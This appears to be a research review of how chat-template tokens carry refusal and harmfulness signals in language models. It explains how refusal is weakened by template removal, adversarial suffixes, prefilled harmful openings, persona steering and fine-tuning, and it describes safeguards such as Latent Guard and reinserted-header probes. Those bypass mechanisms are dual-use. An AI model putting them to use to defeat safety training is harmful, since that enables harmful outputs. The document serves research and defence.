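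The chat models' refusals also usually began with the same few words. Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues trace the concentration to how developers train models. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, training hardly ever covers the later part of a harmful answer.

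They also tested how far an opening can carry a reply by itself. They fixed the first words of replies from base models and counted how often the result was harmful:

| Fixed opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

No edited cache was involved, so the text alone can sustain a refusal. Text can also sustain a harmful answer. When the experimenters started the chat models' replies with more and more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

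In these models, a template-only edit that changes the opening could therefore change most replies, even if its effect through the cache faded quickly. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and some later training methods aim to make refusal continue further into a response.

Changing how a reply opens doesn't always change the rest of it. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, edited Gemma 2 9B after its last layer at every generated token. The model stopped opening with a refusal, but 116 of 240 replies went on to deflect the request. Last-layer edits never enter the cache, so the model's internal processing of the request was intact throughout. An edit at middle layers might last longer.

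### Evidence from editing one prompt token

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that a brief edit can have a lasting effect. They added a steering vector at the final prompt token, which in a chat prompt is the final template token, and then either stopped steering or continued for a set number of generated tokens. They tested two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One of the five tasks was to make the models respond safely to harmful requests from HarmBench.

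For each model and task, the layer and strength were chosen on 50 tuning examples to give the most control while the model kept at least 80% of its score on a test of general ability. Editing one or five tokens often gave much of the same control as editing every generated token, and did less damage to general ability. In OLMo 3 7B, editing more tokens made the model somewhat safer but reduced its general ability more.

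Two other tasks tested whether the effect lasts through a long response. The models solved mathematics problems, writing up to 4,096 tokens, and had to state the final answer in a particular format. Editing only at the start could still change the format of the answer at the end. This is hard to explain by a changed opening word alone, although small changes throughout the solution could have helped carry the effect.

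These results concern inducing behaviour by addition. Zhu and Zhu did not test whether a brief edit can remove refusal, which may be harder, as the toy example shows.

They also worked out how strong a single edit has to be to replace many weaker ones. Suppose that the weaker edit adds a vector with strength λ at every steered token. For one attention head and one later token, the matching strength at a single position is:

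β = λ × (total attention weight on all steered tokens) / (attention weight on the single token)

If λ is 0.1, the steered tokens together receive a weight of 0.6, and the final prompt token receives 0.05, then the single edit needs a strength of β = 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 1.2, which is twelve times λ. In a test with OLMo 3 7B that replaced edits at 128 tokens with a single edit, the predicted strength gave the closest match of the strengths tried.

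The formula works best when the added vector barely changes the attention weights. Those weights also vary across heads and generated tokens, so no single strength can match the weaker edits throughout a reply.

Zhu and Zhu proved that, for one attention head, some change to the last prompt token has exactly the same effect as adding another token to the prompt. The proof holds the other hidden states fixed and assumes a condition on the head's weights. The match holds for a whole family of later hidden states, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. An edited template token can thus act somewhat like an extra instruction that the model keeps attending to, though the proof does not extend to a whole model generating text freely.

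*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors for this purpose and applies them to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, only while the model processes the prompt. It finds that they work mainly by changing the cache. An edit at the first token can affect the response only because later tokens attend to that token.

### Separating the cache from the text

Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't tell whether the effect persists through altered internal states or through the generated words. An experiment on harmless requests could separate the two. The researcher would add a refusal vector at the template tokens, save the first 20 words of the resulting refusal, and save the first 20 words of an ordinary reply to the same request. The model would then continue from each combination:

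| Template tokens | First 20 words | What continued refusal would show |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | ordinary reply | the model refuses without any edit |
| edited | ordinary reply | the cache can restore refusal despite a compliant opening |
| unedited | refusal | the text can sustain refusal without an edited cache |
| edited | refusal | the combined effect of both |

The model should recompute the hidden states of the 20 words in each condition, because states saved from another run would reflect that run's cache. Qi and colleagues' results with base models suggest that the third condition would often produce refusals. The second condition is more informative because little published evidence isolates the cache's effect on refusal.

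### Influence that varies from token to token

An influence that lasts through the response can still vary in strength from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied how an instruction in the prompt affects the tokens of a reply. They ran the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and took the difference between the hidden states at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that made the model sycophantic changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

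An edit at the template also influences later tokens from a distance, so its effect probably varies in a similar way. One could test this with the same method, by running one fixed reply with and without the template-only edit and recording the component along r̂ at every generated token. Peaks in the edited run would show where refusal starts to return.

Heyman and Vandeputte used their finding to design an edit whose strength depends on the hidden state at each token. Most existing methods use one strength throughout. The new edit outperformed existing methods on three benchmarks, and its advantage was clearest among coherent replies.

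Another approach keeps the strength fixed and chooses which tokens to edit. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, gave each method the same budget, defined as the share of generated tokens it could steer. One of their methods edits the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the desired behaviour. The other also keeps a running average of recent misalignment:

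new average = (1 − b) × old average + b × current misalignment

With b = 0.2, one token misaligned by 1 raises the average from 0 to 0.2, and the average falls to 0.16 if the next token is on target. Five such misaligned tokens in a row raise it from 0 to 0.67. A higher average makes an edit more likely, so the method uses more of its budget on sustained drift than on brief lapses.

Both methods changed behaviour more than other ways of using the same budget, especially when the budget was small. The targets included toxicity but not refusal. A template-only edit of 5 positions out of 520 is close to the smallest possible budget, and it is all used before the reply begins, so no edits remain to counter refusal if it returns at, say, the thirtieth word.

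### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or trace, before their answer, and a separate marker closes the trace. The final template token after the request predicts the first word of the trace, so an edit there reaches the answer only after hundreds or thousands of generated tokens.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much the reasoning trace affects refusal. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five traces and five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They then compared the spread of scores across all answers to a prompt with the spread among answers that shared a trace. For example, if one trace always led to a score of 0 and another always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across both traces but 0 within each.

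In all four models, fixing the trace reduced the spread. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused. For many prompts, the template tokens after the request evidently don't determine the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and had the model finish each cut trace ten times to find where in the trace the decision forms. They used 32 prompts for which different traces had led to opposite outcomes. In a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on traces from R1, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. A template edit that changes the first sentence of the trace could therefore determine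 the outcome in the Llama model but have less effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

The reasoning trace also complicates choosing where to extract the refusal direction. In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for GLM-4.7-Flash with reasoning switched off and on. With reasoning off, they selected the direction from the final template token at layer 19. With reasoning on, each prompt produced its own trace and the template positions no longer lined up, so they used the token that closes the trace, at layer 29.

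They also used another language model to find the earliest words that established a targeted behaviour. With reasoning on, 96 of the 97 passages it marked were in the reasoning trace and one was in the answer. But those passages come from four experiments, only one of which concerned refusal.

Template tokens before the trace can still supply a useful direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted one direction from them and another from all the trace tokens, then ablated each at every layer and token. They tested 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. The average compliance scores were:

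| Model | Direction from the template tokens | Direction from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The direction from the template scored higher in three of the models, but the scores varied so much between replies that only the difference in the Llama model stands out. In that model, the template direction apparently misses much of what drives refusal during the trace. Ablation was also less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Both edits were applied to every token, so these results don't show what editing only the template would do.

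The tokens that close the reasoning trace may also have a strong effect. Yin, Leong and colleagues (*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, 2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from hidden states and applied it to every token of the trace. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the trace, and dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close it. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

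The closing tokens are the same after every trace, so the drop in refusal score at those tokens must depend on information from earlier text. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Cutting the trace short also reduced the drop and increased refusals, which suggests that the trace's content helps cause the drop.

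The high score during the trace is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. If so, the plateau would show that the model still detects that the request is harmful, and the drop might exaggerate the change in its tendency to refuse. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed the models' replies.

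A template-only edit to a reasoning model can therefore go in two places: right after the request, or at the tokens that close the reasoning trace. An edit after the request can change the course of the trace, but the trace is long and refusal can return later in it. If the edit is at the closing tokens, it acts immediately before the answer, though the model can still attend to everything in the trace about the request.

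### Later turns in a conversation

In a conversation with several turns, new template tokens follow each user message. An edit at the first set doesn't directly change later sets. But the template tokens after a second request attend to any edited entries still in the cache, as well as to that request and the earlier conversation.

Whether the edited keys and values persist between turns depends on the software. If it keeps the cache, they remain available. If it processes the whole conversation again without the edit, they are lost, and the edit can affect later turns only through the text of the earlier reply. Experimenters who study persistence across turns need to report which of these happens and whether they repeat the edit at each new set of template tokens.

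The available evidence concerns the refusal signal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a gate that detects this signal in the hidden state of the final token. The gate activated for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and for 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. One earlier turn weakened the signal only slightly, though longer conversations could weaken it more. The test did not edit any template tokens, so it does not show how long an edit's effect would last.

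## Why safety that depends on the template is fragile

If a model relies on the template tokens to refuse, it should refuse less often without them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving three models harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without those tokens:

| Model | Refusal rate with the template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
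| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Without the template tokens, all three models refused less often, but most refusals remained, even in Llama 3. A model without these tokens predicts the first word of its reply from the last instruction token, so the hidden state at that token must also be able to produce a refusal.

Weaker safety behavior may not explain the whole drop in refusals. Chat training rarely includes replies that start straight after the user's text, and the unfamiliar format may itself disrupt the model's output. Zhao and colleagues also measured refusal by counting stock refusal phrases, so a reply that merely continued the user's message would count as a lost refusal.

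### Removing the template or replacing it

An earlier study helps to separate these explanations, because it also replaced the template with an unfamiliar one. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, gave the 520 requests in AdvBench to several chat models. In one condition they removed all of the template's control tokens, before and after the request. In two others they used a template from elsewhere, either OpenAI's ChatML or the simple format of the open model Vicuna. The classifier Llama Guard 2 then judged how many replies were harmful:

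| Model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | same as own |

The two Llama models refuse less without a template, but they kept refusing with another model's template. That template is also unfamiliar to them, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop in refusals. Their refusals seem to depend on some sign that the user's turn has ended and a reply should begin, but not on their own particular tokens. Mistral gave fewer harmful replies with another model's template than with its own. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did not show this tolerance for other templates. GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to about 77% of requests both without control tokens and with Vicuna's template.

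Jiang and colleagues measured both how many replies lacked a refusal phrase and how many were harmful, and the two can differ widely. Without control tokens, 90.6% of Vicuna's replies contained no refusal phrase, but only 40.4% were harmful. Zhao and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate how often the models went on to comply.

The tokens before the request also seem to matter. Llama 3 refused 58.9% of AdvBench requests when Zhao and colleagues removed only the template tokens, and 34.6%, as counted by matching phrases, when Jiang and colleagues removed every control token. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different lists of phrases. The opening tokens may signal to the model that it is in a conversation.

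### How training changes the dependence

Template dependence also appears in more recent reasoning models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, gave further safety training to models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and to a small Qwen3 model. They measured the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply, with and without the formatting around the request, and averaged the difference over three test sets. A gap of 10 means that removing the formatting lowered the share by 10 percentage points:

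| Model | Before further safety training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.22 | 12.83 | 6.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.29 | 7.55 | 11.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.75 | 15.81 | 13.46 |

The gap grew in five of the six comparisons. Before the extra training, the 7B model gave safe replies to only about 46% of the prompts with the formatting in place. It had little safety to lose, so the small gaps at the start are not a sign of robustness.

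The training also made the model safer without the template. On the StrongREJECT test set, supervised training raised the 7B model's share of safe replies from 35.1% to 99.0% with the template and from 34.5% to 77.7% without it, so about two thirds of the improvement carried over to requests without the template.

During reinforcement learning, the gap widened over roughly the first 40 training steps and then narrowed, while over-refusal kept rising. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to associate the format with safe replies and later to react to sensitive words. The curves are consistent with this explanation but aren't a direct test of it.

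Training on harmless data can weaken refusal, and the format of that data affects how much. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on ordinary instructions. They formatted the same data with or without the chat template, then tested every model with its normal template. Gemma 2 2B complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before this training, 19.2% after training without the template, and 51.4% after training with it. Training with the template also moved the model's refusal direction further from the original.

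In the harmless data, a helpful answer always follows the template tokens, which may teach the model to comply whenever it sees them. But the models' general ability also improved more when they trained with the template. Both the helpfulness and the safety they learned seem to have been partly specific to the format.

In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, compliance was 18.3%, close to the original rate, when only the small Gemma model used the template. The large increase appeared only when the larger model used it too. These results cast doubt on their explanation, which attributes the loss of refusal mainly to the format that the small model sees.

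### What adversarial suffixes change

An adversarial suffix is a string of mostly meaningless text, added after a harmful request, that a program has optimised to make a model comply. If the request ends at position 15, adding a 20-token suffix moves the template tokens to positions 36 to 40. The causal mask keeps the hidden states at positions 1 to 15 the same, but the template tokens can now draw information from the suffix as well as the request.

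Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced the last token's similarity to the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests, while similarity stayed high with random suffixes.

They then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at that token. These heads attended mainly to the request when a random suffix followed it, but with the adversarial suffix their attention shifted toward the suffix and they wrote much less along the refusal direction. The random suffixes are a good control for the effect of added text, but the experiment covers only one model and one adversarial suffix.

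Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran a much larger test in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They created 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They then sampled 1,000 of the successful attacks and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks failed when they blocked the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked other groups, such as the first words of the reply.

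Position partly explains this result, because a suffix that can't influence the template tokens can't change the first word of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on replies that already began with an agreement to help. For most suffixes, blocking the suffix's influence on the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, so those tokens evidently affect more than the reply's opening words.

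A reverse experiment used 300 pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed run made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, they defined a dominance score for each group of tokens:

dominance of a group = (c · a) / (a · a)

Here a is the total attention output at the final template token in one layer, and c is the part that comes from the group. Suppose a is (4, 0), with (3, 1) coming from the suffix, (0.4, −0.5) from the request and (0.6, −0.5) from all other tokens. The scores are 12/16 = 0.75 for the suffix, 1.6/16 = 0.10 for the request and 2.4/16 = 0.15 for the rest. They always sum to 1.

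In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution shrank. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.55 at layer 20). Handwritten jailbreaks can succeed without such high scores, so this is only one way to weaken refusal.

### Probes inside the template

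Leong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless requests for each of Llama 3 8B's five template tokens at every layer. They classified a hidden state as harmful if its component along that direction was above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. They applied these probes to AmpleGCG's suffixes and PAIR's reworded requests.

Successful attacks lowered the share of hidden states classified as harmful at all five tokens. In failed attacks, the share at the last three template tokens also started low, but it rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near the share for ordinary harmful requests. In successful attacks it rose only a little. A low share in the early layers therefore didn't determine the outcome, because the model could still recover information about harm in later layers.

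The model refused most of the harmful requests used to build the probes, so the probes can't show whether the missing signal represents harm or refusal. If they partly detect refusal, low values are expected in successful attacks, because the model doesn't refuse in those cases.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal intact

Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal at separate tokens and found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal score but leave the harmfulness score high, whereas persuasion can lower both.

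The harmfulness signal persists more often under some kinds of jailbreak than others, and the rate also varies by model. The score stayed positive for 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks but for only 42% to 75% of the persuasive rewordings. For elaborate prompts with a slot for the harmful request, it stayed positive in 100% of cases for both Llama models and 53.5% for Qwen2.

In a suffix attack, the last instruction token is the end of the suffix. Information about harm evidently reached that token even though the refusal signal was weak a few tokens later. This may also resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention. They found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, whereas earlier work had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate.

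Persuasion is a different problem. If a rewording makes a request look harmless at the last instruction token, the model may comply even when the template tokens pass on its judgement correctly. Making the model less dependent on the template would not correct the mistaken judgement.

### A persona can change refusal too

Refusal can also change through a direction that has little in common with the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions that told a model to be compliant with instructions that told it the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18. They added the persona vector at layer 20 and gave the model 313 harmful requests:

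| Condition in Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Complied | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

More than half of the replies with the persona were incoherent, which suggests that much of the drop in refusals reflects damage to the model rather than compliance. The effect was also smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

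Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate on refusal in the late layers. They rely most on the restoration at layer 20, but that result follows almost directly from the design, because the edit removes the persona component immediately after adding it at the same layer, which nearly cancels the original change. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because the persona is added only at layer 20. The restoration at layer 22 is better evidence, since two layers had already processed the added vector by then.

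They also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona, left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised them to 65.5%. A strong refusal signal in the middle layers evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal if something later interferes.

Role-play prompts give a more practical example. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested edits to Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention. Strengthening the refusal direction at one layer left the success rate of role-play attacks at 38.0%. Removing only a persona direction left it at 79.5%, but doing both lowered it to 17.5%. In Mistral 7B, the combined edit only lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

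"Persona direction" refers to different things in different studies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the role-play study reports a similarity of +0.65 between its persona direction and the refusal direction, while Zhong and Li found −0.18.

Ordinary refusals may depend little on a persona. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a persona direction from OLMo-3, the model's decision changed on only one of 100 requests, compared with twelve when a direction tied to its judgements was removed. Adding a large persona vector can therefore disrupt refusal even if the model normally makes little use of that direction. A safeguard that monitors only the refusal direction in the middle layers could miss such a change.

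### A learned weakness or a consequence of position

A refusal signal at the template tokens is not by itself a sign of weakness. Any decision about how to begin the reply has to be present in the hidden state at the final template token by the last layer. For the question about the lights, that hidden state probably also indicates whether the model will answer in English or French. Even a model that judged every request carefully would have a refusal signal there.

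Leong and colleagues' patching experiments, including TempPatch, suggest that refusal depends on the earlier template tokens. Position explains less of this dependence, because the model doesn't predict the reply at those tokens. The dependence may still be ordinary behaviour, similar to how models store information in punctuation.

The training experiments are better evidence that models learn part of the dependence. The final template token has the same role however developers train a model. But when Liu and colleagues also trained their 7B model to give the same safe replies without access to the template, the gap after supervised training fell from 12.83 to 3.57, which means much of the dependence was avoidable.

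It's less clear that reducing the dependence makes a model harder to attack. The same training improved the 7B model's defence against three kinds of jailbreak by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, but it also included harmless requests containing sensitive words, which could explain some of the gain. Leong and colleagues caution that some safety-trained models may not have this weakness.

Concentrating safety at the template tokens is probably most harmful when the model cannot later correct a mistake. A model could form its first judgement at those tokens and still be robust if it reconsidered the request while writing. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of a response, which suggests that the older chat models rarely reconsidered.

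A comparison with a harmless decision would help to settle whether refusal is unusually sensitive to the template. Researchers could train a model to answer questions on some topics in French, then remove the template tokens or patch their values and count how often the language changes. If the language changed as easily as refusal does, the sensitivity would be a general property of chat models. If refusal changed much more easily, the result would support the view that safety training relies too heavily on the template.

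## Building safeguards around these positions

If a few known tokens hold readable information about harm, a developer can check them and act on the result. Researchers have built safeguards that read the end of the request, steer the reply while the model writes it, or insert tokens that tend to trigger a refusal. Others retrain the model so that it still refuses when an edit removes the usual refusal signal.

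### Detecting harm at the last instruction token

Many services screen requests with a separate classifier such as Llama Guard. Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, instead uses hidden states that the chat model already computes. It reads them at the last instruction token without changing them.

To set up Latent Guard, the researchers separately averaged the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at that token, which gives two cluster centres per layer. For a new request, Latent Guard computes the harmfulness score described earlier, the clustering score averaged over all layers.

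A positive average means "harmful". Suppose a model had three layers, and the question about the lights had similarities of 0.55, 0.61 and 0.58 to the harmful centres and 0.60, 0.63 and 0.57 to the harmless ones. Subtracting gives layer scores of −0.05, −0.02 and 0.01, which average −0.02, so the question passes. The check finishes before the model generates any text and doesn't require a second model.

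Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. The figures are the percentages that each guard classified correctly:

| Chat model | Guard | Suffix attacks | Persuasion | Prompts with a slot for the request | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
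| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. Its advantage was largest on persuasion prompts, although it missed at least a quarter of them. It also correctly classified most of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so a service could use it to detect over-refusal, but would need another way to get the model to answer.

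The signal also persisted after harmful fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed. The training loss covered only the answers, so it had little direct effect on the hidden states of the request. An attacker who knew about the guard could also train against its score. Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only to the narrow attack they tested.

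Latent Guard did much worse on text unlike its 200 examples. ToxicChat is a collection of real messages from users to a chatbot:

| Guard | Safe messages passed | Unsafe messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 8B | 83.5% | 31.7% |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 7B | 80.1% | 34.0% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 72.7% |

With Llama 3, Latent Guard caught fewer unsafe messages than Llama Guard 3 and wrongly flagged more safe ones (16.5% against 7.4%). With Llama 2, it flagged 64.7% of safe messages and 72.7% of unsafe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

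A few examples from the new domain can help. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Llama 3 version caught between 25.0% and 52.9% of unsafe items, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added about 50 harmful examples from the dataset, it caught between 83.3% and 96.4% and beat Llama Guard 3 in seven of eight categories. However, they give no figures for safe items. Many items in this dataset are comments rather than requests, so the new examples may have moved the harmful centre towards comments in general, which would make the guard flag harmless comments too.

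### Steering the reply when a probe fires

A check on the request doesn't cover what the model then writes. Leong and colleagues therefore took the harmfulness probes they had built at the template tokens and applied them to the first 50 tokens of replies, some from successful jailbreaks and others to harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers distinguished the two kinds of reply fairly well, and their accuracy stayed steady across the 50 positions.

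They then used the probe to decide when to steer. At one chosen layer, the rule for each generated token with hidden state x is:

if x · d > λ, replace x with x + αd; otherwise leave x unchanged

The vector d points from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. The threshold λ is halfway between the average scores of harmless and harmful replies, and α sets the strength. With the means from the earlier two-dimensional example, (3, 0) and (6, 4), d is (3, 4). The means score 9 and 34, so λ is 21.5. A generated token at (5, 3) scores 27, and with α = 1 the rule moves it to (8, 7). A token at (2, 1) scores 10 and does not move.

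The edit pushes a state that already looks harmful further in the same direction. This is meant to strengthen the signal that leads to refusal, which fades during successful attacks. Leong and colleagues measured how often three jailbreaks succeeded with and without it:

| Model | Jailbreak | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
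| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

Each model's probe was picked for its accuracy on replies to PAIR and AmpleGCG attacks, though on different requests. The AIM result in Gemma 2 is therefore the clearest evidence that the method generalises to another kind of attack.

The same vector, d, is used both to detect harm and to trigger refusal, so an attack that keeps the component along d below the threshold avoids both. Leong and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so how much the method increases over-refusal is unknown. A harmless reply about poisons or weapons might well cross the threshold. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept because it does not remove the model's learned dependence on the template.

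### Reinserting the assistant header

Another way to check a reply is to put template tokens into it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, insert a new copy of the assistant header at intervals while the model writes. Suppose Llama 3 has written 100 tokens in reply to a request as long as the question about the lights, so that the reply fills positions 21 to 120. The check then works as follows:

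1. The software opens a temporary branch of the reply, reusing the key-value cache.
2. It adds the five tokens from the end-of-turn marker to the final newlines, at positions 121 to 125 of the branch.
3. In the "rethinking" version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens and the software looks for a refusal. In the probe version, a linear classifier reads the hidden state of a header token.
4. If the check finds harm, the software stops the reply. Otherwise it deletes the branch, and the model carries on from position 121.

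Unlike the original template tokens, the new header can attend to the 100 tokens of the reply, so it can reveal harm that was hard to see in the request alone.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on about 600,000 hidden states, sampled every 25 tokens from 30,000 conversations. On held-out conversations, it was more than 99.5% accurate at the header and consistently less accurate at the last generated token. The word "assistant" often worked best, while a bare newline worked much less well.

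They also found that harmful and harmless replies became harder to separate at generated tokens as the reply grew longer. This partly conflicts with the steady accuracy that Leong and colleagues found, but their result covers only the first 50 tokens, and "fairly well" is a lower standard than 99.5%. The difference between generated tokens and the header makes sense because a hidden state in the middle of a sentence mostly has to support the next word, whereas the header comes where a model normally determines how to respond to everything before it.

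The main test used prefills, which are openings that someone else writes for the model's reply. Zhang and colleagues gave models up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether each safeguard stopped the reply. With 500 tokens, the results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Safeguard | Stopped, AdvBench | Stopped, HEx-PHI | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
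| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Reinserted header, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Reinserted header, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, similar to the question about the lights. The 14.0% in the top row is the model's own refusal rate, while the rows for the checks count only what those checks flagged. The probe's 0.4% therefore comes on top of the model's over-refusal.

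On seven ordinary benchmarks, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of Gemma 2's replies, even though it checks each reply repeatedly. With a check every 25 tokens, a 500-token reply is checked 20 times. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the checks would stop about 9.5% of harmless replies. The probe's false alarms must therefore occur in fewer than 0.5% of checks or cluster in the same replies.

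The probe lowered the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt against Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. An attack counted as a success only if no check flagged the reply, so a reply that the software stopped after 25 tokens counted as safe even if those tokens were harmful. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the probe still stopped over 99% of replies with a 100-token prefill, and it stopped about 90% after harmful fine-tuning.

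The probe needs access to hidden states, but the rethinking version doesn't, so Zhang and colleagues could test that version on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It raised refusals under 500-token prefills to over 95%. However, it relies on the model to refuse, and it did worse on a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The probe stayed near 100% on that model, so it could still detect harmful replies from the hidden states when the model didn't refuse.

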